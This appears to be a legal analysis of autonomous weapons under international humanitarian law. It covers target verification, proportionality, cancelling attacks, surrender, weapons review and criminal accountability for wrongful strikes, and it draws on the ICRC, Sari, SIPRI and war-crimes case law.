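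The choice of weapon also affects which precautions are feasible. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. A user who launches a Harpy, which has no camera, may therefore be unable to argue that nobody could look at the target if a Harop was available and could have carried out the attack.

Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC but writing in a personal capacity, adds that bombing on "mere suspicion" automatically violates the principle of distinction. His example is a series of American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003. US forces reportedly had good evidence, partly from tracing satellite phones, that some senior figure was in a building, but did not know for certain who it was. Quéguiner doubts that this was enough, because a phone's owner may have passed it to someone else. Someone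 hunting radars similarly cannot tell from a signal whose radar it is.

### How certain an attacker must be

States agree that attackers may act without complete certainty, but not on how much doubt is acceptable. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty sets the strictest standard, requiring attackers to seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt". Many lawyers consider this unrealistic because slight doubt almost always remains in war. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Britain gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest belief, held in good faith, and rules out "mere speculation". Israel's Supreme Court said the army must meet a "heavy" burden before it may treat a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities.

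Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think it is a mistake to look for a single threshold of certainty. Sari agrees and argues that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a misidentification would create. A commander might reasonably act on weaker evidence against what looks like a missile launcher about to fire than against a parked lorry. This is sensible advice for a person looking at a target, but it is harder to build into a munition, because someone has to set the required certainty before anyone knows what the munition will find.

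Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number. On the invented busy road, 47% of the munition's matches were correct, just short of Norway's "more likely than not". The same software reached 90% on the quiet road. For 95% of matches to be correct, the software could wrongly accept at most about 0.5% of civilian vehicles on the quiet road and about 0.05% on the busy one.

A confidence setting in the software cannot satisfy a legal standard by itself. A 95% confidence score usually reflects the images the software's developers used, rather than the current traffic on the road where the munition is searching.

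### The four parts of verification

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, starts from the ordinary meaning of "verify", which is to establish something by evidence. Sari divides the duty into four parts. An attacker must gather information about a possible target, judge how reliable that information is, and classify the target under the law. The attacker must then confirm that the object about to be struck is the one assessed in the first three steps. Sari calls this fourth part "individuation".

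Suppose a drone films a vehicle under some trees. An analyst asks how recent and clear the pictures are, and whether the vehicle might be a decoy. A legal adviser concludes that it is a rocket launcher and a lawful target. The next morning, a pilot checks that the vehicle in her sights is the one in the pictures, and not a timber lorry that has since parked in the same place. If she skips this check, she may strike a vehicle that the analyst and the adviser never assessed, even if their work was excellent.

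The treaty expressly mentions only the legal classification, so Sari finds support for the other parts elsewhere. Additional Protocol I has rules for cases of doubt, which would make little sense if attackers did not have to judge the quality of their information. The US military manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of that information as the first feasible precaution. In 1973, the ICRC's drafters proposed separate duties for the people who launch an attack, because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong and the situation might have changed a great deal since.

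NATO's targeting procedure spreads these parts across several people and sometimes several weeks. Analysts find and describe a possible target, others check the intelligence, reviewers consider whether attacking it would be lawful, and a commander approves it. They all work from a file, and only the crew's "positive identification", immediately before the strike, connects that file to an actual object. When a target appears unexpectedly, a small team may go through the same steps in minutes. Sari concludes that no single step completes the duty, and that it continues until the attack begins. Britain's manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target when the unit using it moves elsewhere.

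### Why approving a type of target is not enough

Delegated targeting separates deciding what kinds of object are lawful targets from confirming that a particular object is one of them. The user can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that decision does not establish that the object a sensor has found is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van, to use Sari's example from *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

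Sari thinks the treaty's wording makes clear that people must verify particular targets, not categories of target. They must verify "the objectives to be attacked" and confirm that it is not prohibited to attack "them". A 1958 ICRC draft required a target to belong to a category of recognised military importance and also required the attacker to have "duly identified" it. National manuals are similar. Norway's requires soldiers planning an attack on a person to locate "the right person", and the American manual requires attackers to confirm that what they are about to attack is the intended target.

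Sari also relies on judgments of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. His defence could not justify the shelling by asserting that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, because the trial judges in 2005 found no credible intelligence that supported treating the target as military. Dragomir Milošević commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo. On appeal in 2009, his lawyers argued that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected this and held that a court must determine whether the people targeted in each incident were civilians or combatants.

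These judgments show that "there were probably soldiers around there" is not a defence. They are less clear about a munition that searches for its own target. Strugar had no credible intelligence, whereas a careful user might have excellent intelligence that every radar of a certain type in a certain valley belongs to the enemy. The tribunal did not have to decide whether holding such a belief before launch satisfies the duty to verify whichever radar the munition later finds.

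Sari thinks it does not, because somebody or something still has to establish that this particular transmitter is one of those radars. The user cannot do this at launch, since the munition has not yet found anything. The duty to verify is therefore only partly met at launch, however careful she has been, and the munition has to do the rest.

### How the work is divided in two kinds of munition

Sari works out the division of labour for two model cases. One is based on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that uses machine learning to recognise targets by camera.

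A pilot normally assigns a particular target to each SPICE-250, which is a bomb rather than a loitering munition, so its standard use is not delegated targeting. According to Rafael, the user's policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. Sari goes further with a hypothetical case in which such a weapon searches an area for several types of vehicle, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose locations it has not been given. The drone in the Swedish test did something similar when it ranked the vehicles on the range.

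| Part of verification | Harpy hunting radars | Munition seeking several types of vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The munition detects transmissions in its search area | The munition scans the area by camera and detects possible targets |
| Judging reliability | The munition compares each signal with stored signatures, to a level of certainty people have set | The munition compares each vehicle with learned features, to a level of certainty people have set |
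| Classifying the target in law | People decide before launch that active enemy radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which types of vehicle are lawful targets |
| Confirming the object | The munition matches one transmitter and dives | The munition chooses among its matches, follows one and confirms it before striking |

People do more in both cases than the table shows. They collect the earlier intelligence, build the target profiles and, in the second case, decide which types of vehicle matter most. But in both cases the munition confirms the individual target.

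Sari considers the Harpy's role modest because it recognises its target by a hostile radar emission, the feature that defines the category. It also strikes once it finds a match, so it does not need to track one object among many. The vehicle-seeking munition does more, because it relies on learned features, such as shape, that are only proxies for what matters legally, and it must follow the right vehicle until it strikes. If it also adjusts its own profiles or the level of certainty it requires, Sari thinks it is hard to tell whether it is still applying a person's legal classification or making a new one.

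Sari probably draws too sharp a contrast between the two. If both armies have the same type of radar, the signal the Harpy matches is only a stand-in for the legally relevant fact, much like a vehicle's shape.

### Whether people may delegate the legal judgment

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine, so the user has to judge every possible strike before launch. It therefore treats activation as the start of the attack, and compares this with a treaty on mines that applies several of the usual rules on attacks when a soldier lays the mine. Other lawyers think that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a target it has selected. If they are right, there is more time to verify the target between launch and attack, but a person or a machine has to do it.

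The first of Sari's three objections is that verification does not divide neatly into legal tasks and technical tasks, which the ICRC allows machines to carry out. When a munition compares a signal with its library, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are parts of a legal duty. The second is that the user cannot classify an object that the munition has not yet found.

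The third is that the ICRC's position conflicts with its other statements. The ICRC writes that people must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. But if the attack begins at activation, the whole search happens during the attack, and with no operator watching, only the munition can collect information about possible targets. Sari also quotes the ICRC's warning that classifying objects as military objectives in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate" a target.

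But the ICRC's warning had an exception, which Sari's shorter version leaves out. The ICRC allows some advance classification of objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and military radars, because their status changes little with circumstances. A user may therefore be able to judge in advance that anything transmitting on certain frequencies in a certain valley will be an enemy radar. If she has good grounds for this, she has made the legal judgment herself, and the munition only acts on it, much as a fuse does.

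Sari would presumably reply that her judgment still depends on a sensor reading nobody has seen. That is true, but the reading matters more in some places than in others. How well the munition tells one signal from another hardly matters if the enemy's radars are the only ones in the valley, but it matters a great deal if there is an airport at one end.

Sari argues that the ICRC's position logically implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, because people would have to make all the legal determinations before launch, but nobody can confirm the individual target until afterwards. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. The duty to verify requires only what is feasible, which weakens the argument. If a user has done everything feasible before launch and nobody can do more afterwards, incomplete verification does not automatically put her in breach.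 She would still have to explain why she chose a weapon that left it incomplete.

Sari proposes letting machines do parts of the verification if they can do them well enough. The treaty imposes the duty on people but does not specify the tools they must use. Another scholar, Damian Copeland, objects that words such as "doubt" in the treaty clearly refer to human thinking. Sari answers that a munition that does not attack when its confidence is too low has the effect the rule requires, and that the issue is whether a reasonable commander would accept the chosen confidence threshold.

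Other things being equal, people must still take part if they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. But if involving them would slow the attack so much that its military advantage almost disappears, Sari would allow a machine to carry out all four parts, including the legal classification. The machine would have to reach the required level of certainty, and the military benefit of relying on it would have to outweigh the likely harm to civilians.

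An army could abuse that exception by claiming that every attack was urgent, though the claim is hard to make for a munition built to wait. A radio link lost to jamming is a more convincing reason than a lack of time for leaving people out of the decision, but the army may have known about the jamming when it chose the weapon.

The ICRC's position is also less absolute than Sari suggests. It says people must judge "whether those processes are sufficient" for an attack to comply with the law, which implies that a machine's matching may sometimes be sufficient. Both sides therefore allow a person to rely on a machine she has good reason to trust. They disagree about cases that are still doubtful when the munition finds an object. Sari would let the machine resolve the doubt if it is good enough at doing so, while the ICRC would require the user to rule out such cases before launch.

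### A radar in a valley and a lorry on a road

For a munition hunting radars, the two views lead to nearly the same preparation. The user has to find out which other radars in the area could match, and whether this could change during the search. On Sari's view, the quality of the munition's signature library is also part of legal verification, so the army should be able to explain why it trusts the library.

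Suppose that, an hour into a search, headquarters learns that a civilian airport has switched on a radar in the frequency band the munition is searching. In Sari's view, the duty to verify still applies, so the planners must act on the news if they can. The ICRC reaches the same conclusion because people must do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. Either way, they need a working radio link to the munition. Without one, only a shorter search or a smaller search area could have protected the airport.

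A munition looking for military vehicles on a busy road fails under both views, at least with the hypothetical software. In the ICRC's example, activating a weapon that looks for a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. For Sari, the software would have to reach the required certainty on that road, and software that is wrong in 53% of its matches would not.

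The two views would differ more clearly if the software were better. If it wrongly matched only one in 100,000 civilian vehicles, 99.9% of its matches on the busy road would be correct. Sari could then accept an unsupervised search there if people could not feasibly do better. Under the ICRC's view, the user might also no longer expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike, but she would have to make that judgment herself before launch. The ICRC also wants a new treaty to keep such weapons away from civilians altogether.

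The disagreement is sharpest over an ordinary lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers, since its military use may not be visible from outside. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons should not attack such objects. Sari's principle leaves open an attack by a machine that could work out how people were using the lorry, though none of the munitions described so far appears able to do this. Because Sari holds that the duty to verify continues until the strike, the machine would also have to notice if the soldiers got out and the owner drove the lorry home.

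## Civilian harm that must be judged before the target is known

Attacking a correctly identified enemy radar can still be unlawful if the strike would kill too many civilians nearby. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics of autonomous weapons mainly object that they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Better recognition software could answer much of that objection, but it would do much less to help a user foresee who will be near the target when the munition dives.

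Three rules depend on knowing the target. Attackers must direct an attack at a specific military objective, must not launch it if they should expect excessive civilian harm, and must call it off if they learn that it would be unlawful. Additional Protocol I sets out these rules for wars between states, but the ICRC notes that the rules on choosing targets and limiting civilian harm are much the same in civil wars.

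### One radar or any radar

Article 51(4) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* prohibits attacks that are "not directed at a specific military objective", such as blindly shelling a town. It also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at such an objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. A user who sends a munition to destroy whichever enemy radar it finds is not firing blindly, but she has not aimed at a particular radar either.

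Lawyers disagree about whether this is specific enough. The treaty defines a military objective but not "specific", and the main commentaries do not explain the word. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, describe the dispute for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which held a workshop with 27 legal experts in November 2022. Some of the experts thought that a specific military objective could be a class of objects or a particular group of targets. The United States similarly argues that a weapon may attack "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" at activation, as long as it keeps to its target profile and a set area.

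Other experts thought the objective must be a single target. Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as lawful. These experts also relied on Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. In their view, the law might forbid sending a weapon to attack several distinct targets on one mission.

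The argument from Article 51(5)(a) seems weaker than the one from tradition. The article deals with area bombing, in which shells meant for a barracks and a depot also land on the houses between them. A munition that dives into one tank does not spread its fire this way. The article also applies only in towns and other places where many civilians live, so it does not cover a search of empty desert.

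Requiring a single target can also produce odd results. Suppose a user knows that an enemy battery has three radars in an uninhabited valley and that nothing else there transmits on their frequencies. She could lawfully attack any of the three, but the requirement would prohibit her from launching a munition at whichever one switched on first. The ICRC does not seem to go this far, because it would allow some autonomous attacks on types of object that are military by nature, such as radars.

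But if knowing the class of target is enough, someone has to decide how broad that class can be. The experts at the SIPRI workshop agreed that a "goal" or a "mission" would be too broad, but that doesn't settle whether the class can be as broad as "military vehicles" or must be as narrow as "radars of this type in this valley". They disagreed about whether a user needs to foresee only the type of target and the area, or also when and where the strike will happen. The time and place can determine whether a strike breaks the rule on excessive harm.

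### A radar beside a clinic

Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule of proportionality and classes an attack that breaks it as indiscriminate. The ICRC also counts indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. For example, if a strike cuts off a clinic's electricity, patients may die days later. The military advantage weighed against this harm must be "concrete and direct", meaning substantial and fairly close, so a vague hope of weakening the enemy does not count.

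Suppose an enemy has parked a mobile radar in open country, two kilometres from the nearest house. A user wants to destroy it before her side's aircraft fly past in an hour and a half. She launches a munition that has no camera and lets it search 100 square kilometres. Before the munition arrives, the crew switches off the radar and drives away. An hour after the launch, the crew parks beside a clinic with forty people inside and switches the radar on again. The munition detects the signal and dives at the radar.

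Most of what the user concluded at launch still holds. The radar is a military objective wherever it is parked, the munition has found the right one, and destroying it would still help the aircraft. But she expected almost no civilian harm, and a strike beside the clinic might kill ten people, which may be excessive. The military advantage could also have changed. If bad weather had grounded the aircraft in the meantime, destroying the radar that morning would have been worth much less.

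The user may not have broken the law, because the rule concerns what she should have expected when she decided to attack. But she gave the munition a large search area because the radar might move, so she can hardly argue that the radar's original field was empty. In the ICRC's view, she had to allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. She would have a better defence if she had good evidence that the radar's lorry had broken down.

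The radar crew also broke the law if it chose the clinic to deter an attack, because Article 51(7) prohibits using civilians to shield a military objective. But under Article 51(8), such a violation does not release the attacker from her duties, so she still has to take the patients into account.

### What a worst-case estimate can settle

Before launching, the user could work out how many civilians a strike would kill if the radar were in the worst possible place. Suppose the crew could park in 50 places in the search area, and a strike would kill no civilians at 49 of them and ten at the clinic. Suppose also that more than two civilian deaths would be excessive in a strike on this radar, although the law sets no such number.

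The worst case is ten deaths, so she should not launch. If she used the average instead, and thought the crew was equally likely to park in any of the 50 places, she would expect 0.2 deaths (10 ÷ 50) and could launch. But that average depends on where the crew tends to park. If the crew parks beside the clinic half the time because it feels safer there, the average rises to five deaths.

A user who relies on an average treats a fact that somebody could check as if it were pure chance. Before the munition dives, someone with a camera drone could see that the radar is beside a clinic. Averaging makes more sense for a gunner, because nobody can find out in advance exactly where a shell will land within the gun's normal spread, and it would be strange to assume that every shell will land in the worst spot.

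The ICRC in effect rejects averaging, because it requires "any and all possible strikes" to be lawful. Whether an army can average harm across strikes depends partly on what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each strike on a target as a separate attack, and some experts at the SIPRI workshop held that "every shot is an attack". The United States has argued that firing a weapon once may be only part of an attack. Suppose an army sends fifty munitions to search fifty areas like this one, and one of them strikes beside a clinic. The army might weigh ten deaths against fifty radars if all fifty launches are one attack, but it has to weigh them against one radar if each strike is an attack.

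Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and Britain, say attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, and gives the example of loitering munitions sent against radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences. Destroying one radar may be worth more if it helps to open a gap for aircraft. But the user must still judge whether each expected strike is proportionate, and the attack as a whole must have definite limits, so an army could not count every radar it hoped to destroy during a war as part of the same attack.

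A worst-case estimate is most useful when even the worst strike would not be excessive. For example, if the radar were about to guide missiles at a transport aircraft full of soldiers, ten civilian deaths might not be excessive, and the user could satisfy this rule without knowing where the radar would be. When the worst case is unacceptable, she can use the estimate to identify which places to exclude from the search area. Excluding the clinic would remove only one of the 50 possible parking places, but it would halve her chances of finding the radar if the crew parked there half the time.

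But the estimate depends on her knowledge of the area, and she may not know about a clinic that opened in a tent yesterday, or a bus that will stop beside the radar for five minutes. She also has to decide how unlikely an event must be before she may ignore it. "Reasonably foreseeable" excludes freak accidents, but leaves unclear whether she should plan for something with a 2% chance. A true worst case would combine the greatest civilian harm with the smallest military advantage, such as a strike on the radar after the aircraft have already passed.

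Attackers must also keep civilian harm as low as feasible, even when it would not be excessive. If the radar stops beside the clinic for only ten minutes, an operator who can see it may be able to wait until it leaves. A user who has accepted the worst case in advance has given up that chance. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military value must attack the one least dangerous for civilians. If there are two tanks in a forest and another outside a clinic, the attacker must choose one in the forest. A munition that dives at the first match does not compare targets. An army could program it to rank them partly by the danger to civilians, but only if its sensors could detect that danger.

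Bruun and colleagues report that a few states and experts see no legal obstacle to programming weapons to calculate elements of military advantage and civilian loss. For instance, a munition with a camera might break off its attack if it counted more than five people near the target. Several workshop participants pointed out that users would then have to express their values in numbers. In this case, the count would also miss the forty people inside the clinic, because a camera above the building would show only its roof.

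### Calling off an attack that nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In the clinic case, the target is still lawful, but the duty to stop applies because of the expected harm to the people next to it.

The munition has no camera, so the danger to the clinic may never become apparent to the user unless a drone crew or someone on the ground reports the radar's new position. Taken literally, the duty to cancel would then require nothing of her, and an army could avoid that duty by choosing weapons that give it no information. The duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon partly prevents this, since an army may have to use a munition with a video feed if one is available.

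States disagree about whether a person must be able to cancel the attack. According to Bruun and colleagues, some read Article 57(2)(b) as requiring human involvement and judgment in real time. This reading has some support in the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which states that "even greater caution is required" when attackers cannot see their target because of distance or darkness. Germany argued in 2020 that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention if users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully. It added that the weapon can deactivate itself if an attack has to end. The treaty's wording also gives Germany's position some support, because it assigns the duty to verify targets to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not specify who must cancel an attack.

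Self-deactivation fulfils the duty only if the munition can detect what has made the attack unlawful. The Harpy breaks off when a radar signal stops, but it would keep diving at a radar that was still transmitting beside a clinic. An army might give a munition a map of clinics and program it to break off attacks within 300 metres of one. That would prevent this strike if the map were up to date and the munition could locate the signal accurately enough, but it would not protect a crowd that had gathered around a radar in a field.

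The workshop participants also disagreed about what the duty requires of weapon designers. Some thought that states must develop weapons so that users can cancel attacks. Others thought that design safeguards are simply features for a commander to consider when choosing a weapon, and that a weapon nobody can stop may still be lawful in limited circumstances. The second view is plausible for a five-minute search of an empty hillside, but harder to defend for an hour's search of a place where people live, because much more can change.

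The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC wants it at least to destroy or disable itself when it no longer serves its purpose. For a loitering munition, that would prevent unexploded warheads from being left in fields after an unsuccessful search, but it would not stop the munition from diving at the radar beside the clinic during the search.

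### Surrendering and wounded fighters

A munition aimed at people must handle changes in the target as well as its surroundings. Article 41 forbids attacking people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or has been left defenceless by wounds or sickness, as long as they do not fight or try to escape. A soldier who was a lawful target when the munition began its dive may gain this protection before it hits.

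States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one lifting a rifle to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still or wave his arms incoherently in pain. Article 42 protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but not airborne troops, and a camera might show only a person under a parachute in both cases.

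In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that machines cannot make such judgments in close ground combat. Autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude, Ramos writes, but a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The story shows how hard these judgments are, but is weaker evidence that people make them well. Ramos concedes that software flagging contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome.

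Bruun and colleagues note that some states and experts accept that machines might one day match or surpass people at recognising targets. If that happened, a munition might detect raised hands that a frightened soldier would miss. But the user would still not know at launch whether the person it found would be fighting, surrendering or unconscious, so she would rely entirely on the munition to detect this.

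Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* or should recognise "in the circumstances". A defender of these weapons could compare them to artillery shells, which do not spare people who surrender either. But a gunner ten kilometres away may have had no way of seeing that a soldier had put up his hands, whereas the munition's camera was pointing at him before the dive. If the recording shows raised hands, the army will find it harder to argue that nobody should have recognised the surrender, although the treaty does not settle whether a sensor reading counts as recognition.

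Article 40 also prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter. The ICRC thinks that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may violate this rule, especially in swarms or large numbers. If an army sends twenty munitions against a dozen soldiers, many of those who survive the first few strikes will be wounded and unable to run or hide, so the remaining munitions may well find them first. A single munition is much less likely to have this effect.

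### Legal review and unpredictable weapons

A legal review should reveal some of these problems before an army has the weapon. Article 36 of the treaty requires states that are developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty binds fewer states than the rules on attacks do because, as Bruun and colleagues note, it is not part of customary law. It does not bind the United States, Israel or Turkey, which have not ratified the treaty, or India, which bought the Harpy and, according to Wikipedia, has not signed it. Many states still consider such reviews good practice.

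Reviewers examine the effects of the warhead, how the weapon delivers it and how the army intends to use the weapon. For a munition that selects its own targets, they also need to know what its sensors measure, what else could match the target profile and how often it makes mistakes in the places where the army expects to use it. They cannot know exactly where a future user will launch the munition, but because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", they can approve it for deserts but not for cities.

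Some weapons are unlawful in themselves because nobody can direct them at a military objective or limit their effects. The experts at the SIPRI workshop broadly agreed that this would be true of a weapon that "targets everything that moves". Uncertainty about which target a weapon will hit does not by itself make the weapon unlawful. A user may be unable to predict which of five enemy radars in an uninhabited desert a munition will strike, but no civilian is in danger. Most of the experts therefore wanted to pay more attention to how people use these weapons, and several thought that the rule against indiscriminate use was the main legal constraint.

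The law does not set a maximum error rate. The ICRC proposes that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which leaves reviewers to decide how much certainty is reasonable.

The experts disagreed about software that keeps learning after launch. At least a handful considered weapons with such software indiscriminate "regardless of how the [autonomous weapon system] is used". A few others replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if reviewers had tested that ability beforehand. The objection is probably strong if the software can change its own target profile in flight, but much weaker if it only learns to fly better in a crosswind.

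The ICRC also thinks that complex swarms using machine learning would probably be unlawful in themselves. It reasons that the swarm as a whole may behave in unexpected ways, so a commander could predict its effects only as probabilities. But a commander can also predict only probabilities for a single munition searching a busy road, and to some extent for artillery. A stronger reason would be that testers could try only a tiny fraction of the ways the munitions might affect one another, so the commander could not trust even the probabilities.

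According to the ICRC, a state also has to review a weapon again if a modification changes how it works or what effects it has. This could become a heavy burden for munitions with learned recognition, because an army at war might want retrained software, such as Scaleout offers, every week. Reviewers in a hurry might check only that an update had fixed the intended problem, such as diving at plywood decoys. But the same update could make the software accept as a target a civilian lorry that the previous version had rejected, and reviewers would discover this only by repeating the earlier tests.

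## Who answers for a wrong strike

A user sends a munition to look for armoured vehicles along a road behind enemy lines. It may search for two hours and strike without anyone's approval. After fifty minutes its software classifies a bus as an armoured vehicle, and the munition dives into it and kills nine passengers. The user, who is forty kilometres away, learns of the deaths from the evening news.

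This case is invented, but *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, describes a very similar one. Suppose the road is the busy one from the earlier example, where a two-hour search had a 51% chance of ending in a wrong strike. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) points out that states agree nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law of war. That leaves the people who launched, supervised, ordered or built the weapon, the state they worked for and the company that sold it.

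### The user and the crime of attacking civilians

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, even if nobody dies. The parallel crime in Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker act "wilfully" and that the attack cause death or serious injury. The SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) predicts that opaque software will make it harder to prove that an attack caused the deaths. That seems a minor obstacle here, because the munition plainly hit the bus, whatever made the software choose it.

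The user's state of mind is a much bigger issue. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This user meant to destroy armoured vehicles, but the prosecutor does not have to prove that she knew about this particular bus. In Bo and colleagues' view, it would be enough that she was practically certain the munition would hit some civilian vehicle, and not knowing which one would be no defence, just as it would be no defence for someone who leaves a bomb in a market not to know whom it will kill.

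A 51% chance falls well short of practical certainty. A user could read the test results, count the traffic, work out that figure and launch anyway, and the ICC would probably have to acquit her.

Other courts might not. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence, in cases including those of Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled Dubrovnik, and the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. A reckless person foresees the harm and unjustifiably risks causing it, while a negligent person fails to foresee harm she should have foreseen.

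Lawyers disagree about whether Article 30 allows liability for anything like recklessness. Many European legal systems recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. ICC judges allowed for this in 2007, early in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. But according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court later refused in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who merely foresee and accept a risk. Bo and colleagues still treat the question as open, partly because the definition of the crime of attacking civilians uses the word "intentionally", which may not mean quite the same as intent under Article 30, though a prosecutor would be unwise to rely on that difference.

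The table shows how the bus case would probably turn out, depending on what the prosecutor could prove about the user.

| The user's state of mind at launch | Under the Rome Statute | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was practically certain of hitting a civilian vehicle | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew the chance was about even | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
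| Did not realise there was a risk, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Checked everything she could and had no reason to expect the mistake | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A commander who approves many searches could fall in a higher row of the table than a user who launches one. Suppose a brigade commander approves ten searches like this one on ten similar roads, each with about a one in two chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the munitions' mistakes are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle. The commander could be practically certain of this without knowing which munition, road or vehicle it would involve. It is unclear whether a court would judge the commander's knowledge by the whole operation or one launch at a time.

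Even a court that accepted recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would have to find that the user had actually thought of the risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute*, which summarises a 2021 article by the legal scholar Marta Bo, predicts that this requirement will not be met in most situations where people and machines share targeting, because the machine changes what the people notice. A user whose munitions have hit only tanks for three months may have stopped thinking that they could hit a bus. Her over-reliance on the machine, a tendency that experiments have measured, would then help her defence.

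A prosecutor would therefore look for documents that show what she knew. If the army's legal review had approved the munition only for areas without civilian traffic, and the manual included that limit, launching it over a busy road would be evidence against her. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under either treaty, but courts can treat a failure to seek information about the target as a sign that the attacker was willing to hit civilians.

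The software could also shield someone who did want to kill civilians. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, examines people who deliberately use learning systems to commit crimes, and worries that the systems' unpredictability will make it hard to prove that these people were aware of the consequences. A malicious user might choose a loose target profile and a road full of buses, then blame the software. Those choices would be some of the best evidence against her, since a user who wanted to hit tanks would have little reason to make them.

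National courts may be able to punish carelessness where the ICC cannot. Some countries criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat such conduct as a disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply to some conduct in war. So if the user launched without bothering to ask about traffic, the most likely outcome, if there is any case, is a reprimand or a court-martial in her own country.

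### Operators, commanders and programmers

Suppose an operator watching the munition's video saw the bus and did not press the abort button. Her lawyer could argue that the crime requires an act and she did nothing. The argument has some force at the ICC. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the law generally treats a failure to act as an act only for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. Additional Protocol I defines the crime by its result, while the Rome Statute defines it by the conduct of directing an attack. The Rome Statute's drafters considered a general rule on failures to act but could not agree on one.

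An operator who watched the munition hit the bus might therefore be guilty under a national law based on Additional Protocol I but not be convicted at the ICC. Her knowledge would be much easier to prove than the user's, because by then the munition had a specific target, which she could see on her screen.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so some lawyers hope that command responsibility can fill the gaps left by Article 30. Some argue, for example, that a commander would be negligent not to install an available software update that made a munition more accurate.

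But Article 28 requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one, because it has no intentions and the Rome Statute applies only to human beings. Comparing an autonomous weapon to a soldier under a commander, as a few scholars do, does not solve this problem. If the user who hit the bus is not guilty, her commander is not guilty under Article 28 either, even if the commander ignored many updates.

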